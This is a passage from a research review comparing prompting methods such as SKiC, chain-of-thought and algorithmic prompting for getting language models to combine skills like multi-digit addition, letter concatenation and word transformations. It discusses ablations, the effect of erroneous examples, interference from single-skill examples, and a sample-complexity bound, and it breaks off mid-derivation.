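On SCAN, SKiC scores 100% and chain-of-thought prompting 72.5%, both with ChatGPT. These scores are not directly comparable with the 99.7% reported for least-to-most prompting, which takes several calls where SKiC takes one. Zhou and colleagues tested an older model on the longest commands, while Chen and colleagues give one overall score per method, with no breakdown by command length. Chen and colleagues' chain-of-thought baseline is also more than four times as high as Zhou and colleagues'.

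### Where SKiC fell short

SKiC helped weaker models too, but their accuracy on harder problems stayed low. With SKiC, LLaMA-65B got 36% of twelve-word last-letter lists, 22% of seven-digit sums, and 8% of five-digit products right. With the other prompts, it got between 0 and 25% of these lists right and none of these sums or products. Oddly, with SKiC it got 97% of two-word lists right but only 81% of one-word lists. Both composite examples have two words, so the model may have been imitating their length as well as their method.

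LLaMA2-70B, its successor, reached 95% at twelve words and 56% on dynamic programming with eight numbers. Its arithmetic accuracy barely changed, at 25% for seven-digit sums and 6% for five-digit products. Even when a prompt sets out the procedure, the model has to carry out dozens of steps without an error, and neither model did so reliably in arithmetic.

Later work with open models was less favourable. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that simple examples could lower accuracy on tasks that combined the skills, even when the prompt also contained chain-of-thought examples.

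Fine-tuning (further training) can beat SKiC, but only on problems of the lengths used in training. Chen and colleagues tested a version of text-davinci-003 fine-tuned on worked dynamic programming solutions with four and five numbers. It scored 100% at both lengths, while SKiC with the ordinary model scored 78% and 62.5%. With six numbers, the fine-tuned model scored 22% and SKiC 54.5%. With eight, they scored 8% and 42.5%.

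They report the same pattern for multiplication, but the scores may contain an error. In one table, the fine-tuned model and ChatGPT with no examples both score 99%, 55%, 1% and 0% for two to five digits. That could be a coincidence, but a copying mistake seems more likely. If the scores are right, SKiC matched the fine-tuned model even at two and three digits, with 100% and 58%.

### Skills or finer steps

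The main problem with the comparison is that SKiC prompts also use finer steps than chain-of-thought prompts, as in the running list of letters and the six-step sum. When SKiC does better, the reason may be the list of skills, the naming of a skill at each step, or just the amount of work written down.

Finer steps can help a lot even when the prompt names no skills. With text-davinci-003 on twelve words, SKiC scores 67 points higher than chain-of-thought prompting, and least-to-most prompting, which names no skills, achieves 49 points of that gain. Algorithmic prompting had a similar effect on addition, but it scored zero on five-digit multiplication, where SKiC's lead is hard to attribute to finer steps alone. A clean test would compare SKiC with a chain-of-thought prompt that has the same steps in the same words and omits only the skills, but most of these experiments lack that baseline.

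The score of a chain-of-thought baseline also depends on who wrote the prompt. Wei and colleagues had three people write chains of thought for a task about whether a coin still shows heads after some people flip it, and accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on the writer. When they tried to prompt a model to reverse a five-item list, two of them could not write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly. One failed prompt therefore proves little about the method, and an addition prompt that does worse than one without reasoning could probably have been improved.

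The last-letter baseline does not look weak in that way. Chen and colleagues got 31% with chain-of-thought prompting at twelve words, and Zhou and colleagues, working separately with two similar models and four examples, got 37.4% and 14%. Zhou and colleagues' scores for least-to-most prompting, 76.6% and 66%, are also fairly close to the 80% from the SKiC experiments.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the choice of example words mattered by writing the last-letter prompts with three different sets, one of them nonsense such as "ashc" and "edhoh". SKiC got 100% each time and chain-of-thought prompting got between 90.8% and 92.5%, which rules out a lucky choice of words as the reason for the gap. They did not vary how the steps were written, although coin-flip prompts with differently written steps had scored 28 points apart.

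## Is it the list of skills or the grounding of each step that helps?

Chen and colleagues tested which part of the SKiC prompt helps by removing one part at a time, using the dynamic programming task with eight numbers. The skill list covers counting the elements of a list, finding the largest number, and adding two numbers. In the composite examples, these skills are named in the steps that use them. For the row 3, 2, 1, 5, one step cites the adding skill for 2 + 5 = 7, then the maximum skill for max(5, 7, 0) = 7.

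One variant dropped the skill list but kept the skill names in the steps. The other kept the list but dropped the names from the steps, leaving only the calculations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Steps name their skills | Steps do not |
|---|---|---|
| With the skill list | 98 | 82 |
| Without the skill list | 94 | not tested |

Chain-of-thought prompting scored 72%. Removing the names cost 16 points and removing the list only four, so on this task grounding mattered more.

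The skill names also worked when the prompt had no list of skills. Most of their benefit therefore seems to come from having the model name each operation before carrying it out. The list added little information, since any model that can attempt this task already knows how to add two small numbers and pick the larger one.

The empty cell in the table is the clean baseline, which the other comparisons also lack. This baseline would score 78% if the two losses added up. It would score 82% if the list is useless without the names, and ten of the 26 points between SKiC and chain-of-thought prompting would then come from how the steps are written. The losses could also combine in some other way.

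It is also unclear which model produced the four scores. Chen and colleagues attribute them to ChatGPT, but their detailed results list 72% and 98% for GPT-4, and 55.5% and 92% for ChatGPT. All four scores are probably GPT-4's and the label is wrong. If only the 72% and 98% are GPT-4's, then removing the list raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 92% to 94%, and removing the names lowered it by ten points. Either way, the names matter more than the list, which may have contributed nothing.

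Even the four-point difference could be chance. Scores on this task come in half points, which would fit 200 test problems, so four points would be eight problems. The 16-point loss is too large to be chance, but it comes from one task, one model and one wording of each prompt, and the skills were simple ones with familiar names.

### Detailed steps without a skill list

Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) got large gains from detailed steps alone. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* introduced their method, algorithmic prompting, which ranked between chain-of-thought prompting and SKiC on seven-digit sums. (A different Zhou and colleagues proposed least-to-most prompting.) The addition prompt has no list of skills. It solves three sums, 128 + 367, 9980 + 29 and 802 + 7145, and at every step it writes out the remaining digits, adds the last pair and works out the carry.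 For the last digits of 128 and 367, the steps are 8 + 7 + 0 = 15, 15 > 10, the remainder 5 as the answer digit, and (15 − 5)/10 = 1 as the carry.

The answers in these examples have at most five digits. Zhou, Nova and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on answers of up to 19 digits, the length at which the model began to run out of context. At 19 digits it got 90.5% right with algorithmic prompting and 9.5% with the best alternative, plain question-and-answer pairs. Algorithmic prompting also scored 65.6% on 14-digit subtraction, against 16.7% for the best alternative, and 79.7% on multiplication with seven-digit answers, against 5.5%.

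Prompt length does not explain this. In a test that mixed addition and subtraction, adding plain question-and-answer pairs to the standard prompt until it was as long as the algorithmic one did not improve accuracy.

The model got every single-digit sum right, even in the solutions that still ended in a wrong answer. In more than half of those solutions, it miscopied the remaining digits of the second number. Most mistakes came in the early steps, when the lists of digits were longest. Similarly, in the last-letter task, models found the letters and then failed to join them.

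### Ambiguous examples

Zhou, Nova and colleagues argue that ordinary worked examples fail because they are consistent with more than one rule. Suppose a prompt adds 182 and 376, showing only the digits and the carries: 0 for 2 and 6, 1 for 8 and 7, and 0 for 1 and 3. A person sees that a pair carries when its sum exceeds nine, but the example also fits the rule that only the second pair carries, or that a pair carries when one digit is odd and the other even.

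The paper's illustration of a wrong rule is that two even digits always carry. That rule does not fit the paper's example, because 2 and 6 are both even and do not carry, but the argument doesn't depend on the illustration.

To test the argument, they removed the carry calculation from the algorithmic prompt. The examples still gave the sum 15, the answer digit 5 and the carry 1, but didn't show how the last two follow from the first. Accuracy dropped markedly on longer sums. It also dropped when the model had to pick out a digit by its position in the full number. In the original prompt, the model copies the unused digits to each new line and always takes the last one, which is easier.

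Their terse scratchpad prompt, which shows only the remaining digits, the answer so far and the carry, did extremely badly, worse than any other format. A version that also showed each sum did much better. They suggest that the terse format was rigid enough to stop the model from answering as it normally would, but too unclear to teach it the procedure. Something similar may have happened when chain-of-thought examples made text-davinci-003 worse at addition than plain question-and-answer pairs did.

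These results are relevant to SKiC because a skill name can also remove ambiguity. If a step shows only that 5, 7 and 0 lead to 7, the operation could be taking the largest number or the middle one in the row. Naming the maximum skill makes clear that the step takes the largest.

In another experiment, they stripped most of the natural language from the addition prompt, leaving symbols and the keywords Len (for length) and Max. Accuracy fell slightly. It fell further when they replaced the keywords with the meaningless VBZ and UXO, and dropped sharply when they used Str and Min, which normally mean something else. The calculations were the same in all three versions, so the model partly relied on what the names already meant.

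That fits the removal test, in which skill names helped without any definitions. It also suggests that a SKiC prompt would work less well if its skills had misleading names. Chen and colleagues deleted the names but did not replace them with wrong or meaningless ones, which would have shown whether a name must be accurate or only mark where one operation ends and the next begins.

### Showing the simple skill as well

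The skill list hardly mattered in the removal test, but Zhou, Nova and colleagues found a case where examples of a simple skill helped a lot. They extended addition of two numbers to addition of several numbers, and then to multiplication as repeated addition, so that 3 × 7 becomes 7 + 7 + 7. The combined prompt had two examples of adding two numbers, one of adding three and one of turning a multiplication into a sum. They compared it with a prompt that had only the example of the extended task.

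The combined prompt did much better. It did about as well as a version with the two-number examples rewritten in the format of the longer task. The model could therefore use the simple skill without seeing it in exactly the form the larger problem required. Both prompts included the full addition procedure. Test answers had up to ten digits, while answers in the examples of the extended tasks had at most four.

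The extra examples may have helped simply because there were more of them. In an earlier experiment, a prompt with four subtraction and two addition examples did better on subtraction than the four subtraction examples alone, but six subtraction examples did just as well as the mixture. The combined prompt for the extended tasks also contained more worked additions than the prompt it outperformed, and Zhou, Nova and colleagues did not match the number of examples in that comparison.

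The comparison also covers only problems that require closely related skills and have solutions that fit in the model's context. When the prompt mixed detailed addition with the looser reasoning of word problems, the reasoning got worse, an effect called interference.

This result probably differs from the dynamic programming result because the skills were harder. Code-davinci-002 couldn't reliably add two long numbers without instructions, whereas the skills in the dynamic programming list were trivial. Listing skills is likely to help most when the model cannot already perform them.

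### When the examples contain mistakes

If a prompt works by teaching a procedure, mistakes in the procedure should lower accuracy. Zhou, Nova and colleagues introduced errors into the addition examples by changing the second digit in some or all of the sums, so that 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 became 8 + 6 + 0 = 15. They left everything else unchanged, including the final answers. Accuracy fell only a little when a minority of the steps had errors, but it fell close to zero when all of them did.

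In the example 128 + 367, the changed digit is one too low at every step. A model that imitates this and then adds those digits will get the wrong total. When only some steps are wrong, the others still show the correct pattern. Zhou, Nova and colleagues conclude that the model follows the procedure in the prompt rather than just imitating its format. They also found that whenever the model's final answer was right, all its intermediate steps were right too.

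Earlier experiments had suggested that mistakes in examples hardly matter. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave 12 models examples for 26 classification and multiple-choice tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. Replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones lowered scores by zero to five points. Replacing the input texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores more, by three to 16 points for several of the models.

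Min and colleagues infer that examples mainly show the model what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and what format to use. The model already associates a favourable review with the word "positive", so it does not need the examples to teach it this. Their study covers answers, not reasoning steps. They also caution that models may rely more on correct answers in the examples when a task is artificial, as most of the tasks in the SKiC experiments are.

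*Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) did alter the reasoning, using equations such as 5 + 3 = 7 and dates off by a couple of days. The table gives the percentage of problems PaLM-62B solved.

| Task | Examples without reasoning | Correct reasoning | Wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems | 10.1 | 27.4 | 24.4 |
| Dates | 31.6 | 45.2 | 44.8 |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
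| Sports | 71.1 | 93.7 | 46.0 |

On word problems, examples with wrong equations still produced more than four fifths of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. The sports task was the exception. It asks whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. The reasoning gives the player's sport and the activity's sport so the model can check whether they match. When the examples assigned the activity to the wrong sport, accuracy fell slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

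The wording of the examples also mattered. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh rewrote the reasoning in the word order of Yoda, the *Star Wars* character, as in "With 5 toys, Shawn started." Every fact stayed correct, but the score on sports fell to 68.3%, below the score without reasoning. On word problems, the score fell only to 23.2%.

These findings are compatible with those on addition if the harm from mistakes in the examples depends on what the model has to learn from them. A model that can already add 5 and 3 can ignore a false equation and still learn to write equations. In the sports task, the reasoning contains the comparison that decides the answer. In 19-digit addition, the model almost always fails unless the prompt gives it the procedure, so it has little other means of finding the answer when the procedure is wrong. If so, mistakes in a SKiC prompt should do the most harm on the problems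 where SKiC helps most, though neither of the 2022 studies tested such prompts.

The kind of mistake also matters. Min and colleagues cite Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's finding that reasoning taken from a different example lowers accuracy substantially. Such reasoning is unrelated to the question, whereas steps with a false equation are still relevant to it.

### Content and structure in newer work

Researchers in 2025 studied the same question in training, where a model learns from many worked solutions. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) argues that the structure of the reasoning matters and its content largely does not. A model trained on solutions with 70% of the digits corrupted averaged 62% on the tests, 4.3 points less than one trained on correct solutions. A model trained on solutions with all the digits corrupted averaged 2.7%.

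So content does matter when none of it is reliable, as it did in the addition prompt. *Shape of Thought* (2025) suggests that solutions with wrong final answers can still be useful for training because many of their individual steps are correct. A model has far less opportunity to separate good steps from bad ones in a prompt with three examples, so this tolerance for errors may not carry over from training to prompting.

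A second result fits less well with the idea that good steps help. In *The Curse of CoT* (2025), examples with dummy reasoning worked better than examples with real reasoning on MiniARC, a set of small visual puzzles, and on COGS, a test of compositional generalization in language. *The Curse of CoT* tests the explanation that reasoning puts distance between the examples and the answer, which makes it harder for the model to learn from the examples. Moving the reasoning in front of the examples improved performance a lot, but answering directly still worked better. On the word problems of Wei and colleagues, by contrast, real reasoning did better than a row of dots. Whether reasoning helps therefore depends on the task, and long, detailed steps can hurt performance.

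Examples with correct reasoning can also lower accuracy when their problems are altered. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) added distracting facts to logic examples and reordered the premises, but left the reasoning and answers unchanged. In maths examples, they added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles when the question was how many there were. The altered examples could lower accuracy substantially, especially with smaller models, harder tasks and a larger share of altered examples. The researchers tested several generations of open models, including the 2026 model Qwen 3.5.

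Their explanation is that a model infers more from examples than the rule for getting the answer, including what kind of problem to expect and which details to attend to. Even accurate steps can therefore mislead it. The composite examples in a SKiC prompt should have correct steps and also resemble the problems the model will be given.

A model may copy steps from an example that only looks similar. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model that saw an example about splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums of around 18. Asked about a number divisible by 22 that also involved the digits 1 to 8, it concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18. The paper treats this as a misapplied shortcut, but the conclusion is correct if the number uses each digit once, as the wording suggests. The digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires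 the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. That difference must be even and cannot exceed 16, so it is zero. The copied step was therefore right, and the model still needed to require that the last digit be even.

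## When do examples of single skills make composition worse?

Examples of a simple skill helped a model add several long numbers. On other tasks, models given examples of only single skills often fail to combine them, and adding more such examples can lower accuracy.

*Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (Xu, Shi and Liang, 2024) tests prompts that show each skill alone and never in combination. One task uses two invented notations. An asterisk before a word means the model should capitalise it, so "* apple" becomes "APPLE". Parentheses around two words mean it should swap them, so "( farm frog )" becomes "frog farm". After ten such examples, the model sees "( * bell * ford )" and should answer "FORD BELL".

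Llama2-70B scored 100% on capitalising and on swapping when tested on each skill separately, but 37% on the combined task. When the ten examples were composite, such as "( * good * zebra )" with the answer "ZEBRA GOOD", it scored 100% on the combined task. The model could therefore produce the right answers, but it did not work out from the two separate notations what they meant together. GPT-4 and Claude 3 also failed on an example in the paper, which gives no scores for them.

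Xu, Shi and Liang point out that composite examples turn the combination into one more task that the model can copy directly. The 100% score with these examples therefore does not show that the model combined the skills.

### Separate parts and sequences

Whether single-skill examples are enough depends largely on how the skills are combined. Some combinations apply each skill to a different part of the input, so the answer to (x, y) is f(x), g(y). For example, given "684 cat", the model has to add one to the number and capitalise the word. Other combinations apply one skill to the result of another, so the answer is f(g(x)), as when the model has to swap two words and capitalise them. The table shows Llama2-70B's percentage scores.

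| Skills | How they combine | Each skill alone | Combined, after simple examples | Combined, after composite examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise, add one | Separate parts | 99 and 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Past tense, add one | Separate parts | 100 and 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Past tense, swap | Sequence | 99 and 100 | 62 | 98 |
| Capitalise, add two numbers | Sequence | 99 and 99 | 44 | 100 |
| Capitalise, swap | Sequence | 100 and 100 | 37 | 100 |
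| Remainder, sum plus one | Sequence | 43 and 90 | 1 | 12 |
| Opposite, swap | Sequence | 65 and 100 | 0 | 37 |

The last two rows provide little evidence about composition, because the model was already poor at one of the skills and did badly even after composite examples. The three rows above them are more informative because the model had nearly mastered both skills, yet its score still fell by 37 to 63 points when it had to combine them.

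The scoring may exaggerate the contrast for weaker models. The appendix defines accuracy as the share of words that match the right answer. On "684 cat", a model that adds one but doesn't capitalise gets half the words right. On "( * bell * ford )", a model that applies only one skill answers "ford bell" or "BELL FORD" and gets none right. Half-right answers could account for much of the 57% to 74% that five of the nine models scored on the "684 cat" task, but not for Llama2-70B's 97%.

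Larger models did better on the tasks with separate parts, but size had no consistent effect on tasks that applied skills in sequence. On capitalise-and-swap, the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 7%, 1% and 37% respectively. On past-tense-and-swap, the smallest model of the first Llama generation scored 57% and the largest scored 5%, which Xu, Shi and Liang attribute to an unknown quirk of its training. The newer Llama 3 improved more clearly, scoring 52% on capitalise-and-swap with 8 billion parameters and 72% with 70 billion.

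They explain the difference with a very simplified model of attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of its input. Each input x is a list of d numbers. Each skill k has its own answer, y⁽ᵏ⁾ = ⟨w⁽ᵏ⁾, x⟩, which is a weighted sum of some of those numbers, and the prediction counts as correct if it has the right sign. Two skills have "confined support" if each depends on its own set of numbers and the inputs in its examples are close to zero everywhere else. One set could describe quantities, for instance, and the other the form of a word. If S₁ and S₂ are examples of the two skills, and the two sets of numbers vary almost independently, they prove that with high probability

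Acc(S₁) + Acc(S₂) ≤ Acc(S₁ ∪ S₂),

where Acc is the accuracy on the combined task. The examples of one skill then leave the other undisturbed, and the model benefits from both. They also prove that when the skills overlap, there is a case in which Acc(S₁), Acc(S₂) and Acc(S₁ ∪ S₂) are all equal, so the second set of examples adds nothing.

This explanation fits the success on separate parts better than the failure on sequences. In the simplified model, each skill works directly on the input, never on another skill's output, and the combined answer is a list of the separate answers. The proof therefore treats a sequence as two overlapping skills and leaves out the step of passing an intermediate result from one to the next.

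*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) found the same division with written instructions. Each skill edits either the name or the total in a record, and has a document with a procedure and two worked examples. The prompt includes the documents for two skills and the order in which to apply them, but no example of the two together. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, did about as well in one call as in two separate calls on 16 of the 18 pairs of skills that edit different fields. It did significantly worse in one call on all six pairs where both skills change the total and the order matters. The two smaller Qwen models also did worse in one call on most of the pairs that qualified for the test.

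These documents describe the procedure in words, so they are closer to the skill list in a SKiC prompt than bare examples are. So even a description, worked examples and a stated order were not enough for a model of this size when one edit depended on the other. Most of the paper's experiments replace the text with short blocks of learned numbers, one per skill. These did far worse, averaging at most 7.6% accuracy in one call and at least 88.2% in two.

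But the division into parts and sequences does not predict every result. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model that learns rules for coloured grids from three examples. The model rotated a pattern correctly in all 72 tests and reflected it correctly in all 72. When it also had to move the pattern to a marked position, it still got all 72 rotations right but only 47 of the 72 reflections, although both tasks apply two operations to the same pattern. The examples already showed the full combination, and the model does not process language, so the result is only loosely relevant to prompts that show skills separately. But it suggests that the choice of operation can matter as much as the way the operations are arranged.

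### Adding more examples of each skill

The results so far show that simple examples can be insufficient, but not that they do harm, because Xu, Shi and Liang did not compare their prompts with ones that left the simple examples out. Their follow-up with Zidong Liu varied the number of examples. It is also closer to SKiC, because most of its prompts include some composite examples.

Liu and colleagues tested twelve open models: seven from the first two Llama generations, Llama 3.3, two Mistral models, and two smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The nine tasks each combine two skills, mostly the same ones as before. Each prompt contained 2 to 30 examples of each skill and 0 to 10 composite examples, shuffled together. They ran most tasks on about 100 prompts and averaged the results over four shuffles.

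Adding composite examples improved accuracy, but adding single-skill examples lowered it for most models in most settings. For Llama-13B, average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples of each skill rose from 2 to 30. With enough composite examples, the largest models, such as Llama2-70B, were already so accurate on many tasks that extra single-skill examples made little difference. On harder tasks, such as finding opposites and swapping them, their accuracy also fell substantially.

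Adding composite examples also lowered accuracy on tests of a single skill. Examples of either kind therefore seem to bias the model towards the task they show.

The prompts in this comparison had at least two simple examples per skill, which is about the number in a typical SKiC prompt. A prompt with five composite examples contained between four and 60 simple ones. The experiment shows that adding many simple examples does harm, but not that the first one or two per skill do. This removes much of the apparent conflict with Chen and colleagues' results.

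### One skill instead of two

Liu and colleagues examined the opposite-and-swap task to see what the models were doing wrong. An asterisk before two words means the model should replace each with its opposite, so "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash sign after two words means the model should swap them, so "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad". The composite query "* Rich Humble #" should give "Proud Poor".

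The models often carried out just one of the skills. Liu and colleagues counted the answers that were correct for the combined task, for opposites alone, and for a swap alone. As they added examples of opposites, while keeping ten swap examples and five composite ones, the share of answers that gave only the opposites rose and the other two shares fell. Removing all the swap examples did not change the trend. Adding composite examples instead raised the share of fully correct answers.

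Their explanation is that a model may match the query to examples of any of the three tasks, with probability proportional to the number of examples of that task. If so, adding simple examples makes the model less likely to match the query to the composite ones, and a model that sees many examples of opposites will tend to find opposites.

Five composite examples make up 56% of a prompt that has two examples of each skill (5/9), but only 8% of one that has 30 of each (5/65). If the effect of composite examples were strictly proportional to their share of the prompt, accuracy would have collapsed, but Llama-13B's average fell by 7.5%. In another comparison, only two of 62 examples (3%) were composite, and average accuracy on the nine tasks still ranged from 32.6% for Llama-7B to 80.8% for Llama2-70B. The models must have given composite examples much more weight than their share would justify,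 so the explanation probably gets the direction of the effect right but overstates its size.

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, give independent support for the idea that models mix tasks. They put examples of several tasks in one prompt, 20 of each in random order, and measured how much probability the model gave to each task's answer. After sums with answers in digits, English, French and Spanish, for instance, the model had to continue "91 + 83". They describe the result with the rough formula

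P(answer | prompt) ≈ Σₜ P(answer | task t, prompt) · P(task t | prompt),

where t runs over the possible tasks. GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B all spread a noticeable part of their probability over at least two tasks. The shares did not match the examples exactly, since Llama-3 preferred digits and Qwen preferred English words.

A small model trained from scratch followed the examples more closely. It had learned to pick out one character from a string of eight, and the examples in each training prompt all picked the same position. When half the examples in a prompt picked the second character and half picked the sixth, the model gave each of those two characters a probability of about 50%.

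In this formula, the combination of two skills is another task t. A prompt with only simple examples gives the model no direct evidence for that task, which may be why Llama2-70B mostly failed at capitalise-and-swap. But the queries of Xiong and colleagues did not indicate which task was wanted, whereas a query with both an asterisk and a hash sign does. We still need to explain why the models in the experiments on skills made so little use of that information.

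### Matching on symbols

The models responded to the symbols, but in the wrong way. Liu and colleagues tested this by changing either the words or the symbols in the composite examples. In one version, they kept the asterisk and hash sign but replaced the words with a capitalisation task, so that "* Accept Low #" became "ACCEPT LOW". Adding simple examples still changed accuracy. In the other version, they kept the words but replaced the symbols with parentheses in both the composite examples and the query, so that "( Rich Humble )" should give "Proud Poor". Adding simple examples then made little difference.

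The simple examples influenced the model mainly when they shared a symbol with the query. In "* Rich Humble #", the asterisk matches all the examples of opposites and the hash sign matches all the examples of swapping, and each match favors applying only that one skill. Changing the symbols removes this interference, but it also removes the connection between the query and the skills, so the simple examples can no longer help.

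Attention measurements also support this. Liu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a fixed set of examples and recorded its attention on 100 queries that needed one skill and 100 that needed both. On opposite-and-swap, attention was as similar between the two groups as within each group, so the model seemed not to distinguish composite queries from single-skill ones. On opposites combined with the past tense, a task the model did well, attention differed clearly between the groups.

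When the model answered a composite query, it also paid more attention to composite examples than to simple ones, though the amounts were of the same order of magnitude. This is consistent with the extra weight composite examples seem to have. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of attention alone does not prove confusion, since a model could attend to all the examples and use each kind differently.

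### Chain-of-thought examples

Writing out the intermediate step should help, because each step then needs only one skill. Liu and colleagues rewrote the composite examples so that "* Rich Humble #" first becomes "Poor Proud #" and then "Proud Poor". The asterisk disappears in the first step, leaving only the "#", which signals a swap.

The models usually copied the two-step format, but they sometimes applied the wrong skill at a step. For "* Grow Respect #", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect #", but then wrote "Respect Grow" instead of "Disrespect Shrink". It had swapped the words as required, but it also took their opposites again, which undid the first step. Adding more examples of single skills continued to lower accuracy.

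In prompts with 30 examples of each skill and two composite ones, chain-of-thought examples raised average accuracy for seven of the twelve models and lowered it for five. All the Llama2 models did slightly worse. The two largest gains came from newer models with 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 rose from 77.2% to 92.2%, and the larger of the models trained on DeepSeek's output rose from 71.3% to 85.9%. Liu and colleagues conclude that plain chain-of-thought examples may not help, which is a fair summary of the results for the older models. For the newer large models, two examples with written-out steps helped a lot despite the 60 simple examples around them.

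Labeling each example also helped a little. Liu and colleagues marked the examples and the query "simple1", "simple2" or "composite" and tested nine of the models with five composite examples. Average accuracy rose for all nine, by 0.1 points for Llama2-13B to 11.4 points for Llama-7B, but it still fell as the number of simple examples grew. The labels identified the type of each example, but not which step of the combined task each simple example belonged to. Liu and colleagues then designed a format that shows the step, and it worked better for most of the models.

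### The order of the examples

The order of the examples in the prompt also affects accuracy. On opposite-and-swap, Liu and colleagues compared shuffled examples with three fixed orders, which put the composite examples first, in the middle or last. The accuracy of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B differed drastically between the four arrangements. Liu and colleagues shuffled the examples in their main experiments so that no particular order would distort the results.

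Shuffling the examples is reasonable for measuring the effect of their number, but it makes the prompts less like those that people write. The headings in a SKiC prompt separate the skills from the composite examples, so the model does not have to work out whether an example shows one skill or two. With shuffled prompts it does, and the experiments suggest that it often gets this wrong. They do not measure how often it would make this mistake with a well-organised prompt.

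### A detailed procedure inside word problems

Examples of a skill can also do harm by changing how the model writes its answer. Zhou, Nova and colleagues found this when they tried to use their detailed addition procedure in grade-school word problems. They selected 108 problems that need only addition. A typical one gives the number of toy cars that two children have and how many more an older brother has, and the model must find the total.

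The prompt contained eight solved problems. Two of the solutions worked out each sum with the full procedure, listing digits and carries, and the other six gave each sum directly. Each solution began with a flag for its kind, and Zhou, Nova and colleagues added one of the two flags to the test question to choose how the model should add.

With the flag for the detailed procedure, the model used the procedure in 86% of its answers and solved far fewer problems than with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. With the other flag, it never used the procedure and was about as accurate as with the ordinary prompt. Both prompts contained the two detailed examples, so the harm came from writing out the procedure in the middle of the reasoning, and the other flag was enough to prevent it. The models in the experiments with shuffled symbols had no such reliable signal.

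Zhou, Nova and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of writing do not mix well because the model solves word problems with loose reasoning it learned in training, while the procedure requires it to follow strict instructions. Very similar skills did not cause the problem. Adding four subtraction examples to a prompt with two addition examples barely changed accuracy on addition.

The procedure also had little room to help on this test, because the answers averaged 2.4 digits. A model that can solve word problems usually adds such numbers correctly without writing out the carries, so a detailed addition skill was more likely to lower accuracy than to raise it.

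Two changes reduced the interference. The first was to begin each solution with a short plan of the steps. This recovered part of the loss, but the model still did much worse than it did with a plan and no procedure.

The other change was to move the procedure out of the answer. One copy of the model solved the word problem and marked each sum with special symbols, and a second copy, given the addition prompt, worked out each sum and returned the result. Zhou, Nova and colleagues tested this on about 50 problems with larger numbers, whose answers averaged 7.2 digits. The table gives the percentages.

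| | Problems solved | Correct reasoning | Correct sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary chain of thought | 27.4 | 70.6 | 61.9 |
| A second model does the sums | 55.8 | 57.7 | 98.4 |

The second model doubled the number of problems solved, entirely because the sums were right. The reasoning was 13 points worse, which Zhou, Nova and colleagues attribute to interference from the special symbols. But in a set this small, 13 points is only six or seven problems, so the difference could be chance. The problems with small numbers are stronger evidence of interference.

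This result qualifies the case for putting everything into a single prompt, because a detailed skill lengthens the answer and can interrupt reasoning of a different kind. The digit-by-digit addition skill helped Chen and colleagues' model with multiplication, but multiplication is pure calculation, so there was no looser reasoning to interrupt.

### Tasks and models in the experiments

Most of this evidence comes from small invented tasks that combine two skills and have answers of one or two words or numbers. The invented symbols make these tasks harder than they need to be, as the meaningless keywords did in the addition prompts. An asterisk gives no hint that it means "opposite", so the model has to learn the meaning from the examples, whereas a SKiC prompt uses descriptive names and explains each skill.

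Some of the failures may also come from the scoring, because many words have more than one good opposite and the test accepts only one. The expected opposite of "eager" is "listless", so a model that wrote "reluctant" would lose the point even if it had combined the two skills correctly. This would lower the score on opposite-and-swap whatever the examples were, so it cannot explain why accuracy fell as the number of simple examples rose.

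Written instructions might help stronger models. Xu, Shi and Liang report that instructions helped open models little but did help ChatGPT and Claude 3, though they did not measure by how much. The one instruction they print assigns the asterisk to swapping and a hash sign to capitalising, which does not match the task they describe. If the open models received that text, it could have misled them.

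These studies also tested a limited range of models and tasks. Liu and colleagues tested only open models, the newest from around the start of 2025, and say they left out the most powerful models, such as GPT-5, for lack of resources. They also did not test the more complex tasks that people give AI assistants. The evidence of interference in word problems comes from a single GPT-3 model from 2022.

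## Why would linking each step to a skill help?

When a prompt mixes examples of single skills with examples of their combination, a model often applies only one of the skills. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the prompt not showing which step of the combined task each simple example belongs to. To support this explanation, they work out how many examples a learner needs with and without that information.

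In their theory, a task has T steps, and each step applies one function from a finite set H. The learner knows the set but not which function each step uses. The whole task is

f(x) = f_T(… f₂(f₁(x)) …).

In the opposite-and-swap task, T is two, f₁ replaces each word with its opposite, and f₂ swaps the two words.

### How many examples a learner needs

Suppose the learner sees k composite examples, each with an input and a final answer but no intermediate results. Choosing one of |H| functions at each of T steps gives |H|ᵀ possible combinations, and the learner picks any combination that fits all k examples. The pick could still be wrong. If a combination gives wrong answers on more than a share ε of inputs, its chance of fitting all k examples is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is less than e^(−εk). Liu and colleagues add up this chance over all the combinations and set the total equal to δ, the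 risk of failure that the learner accepts. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error rate is at most

(T ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / k.

This learner treats the task as one block, so the number of examples that guarantees a given error rate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps.

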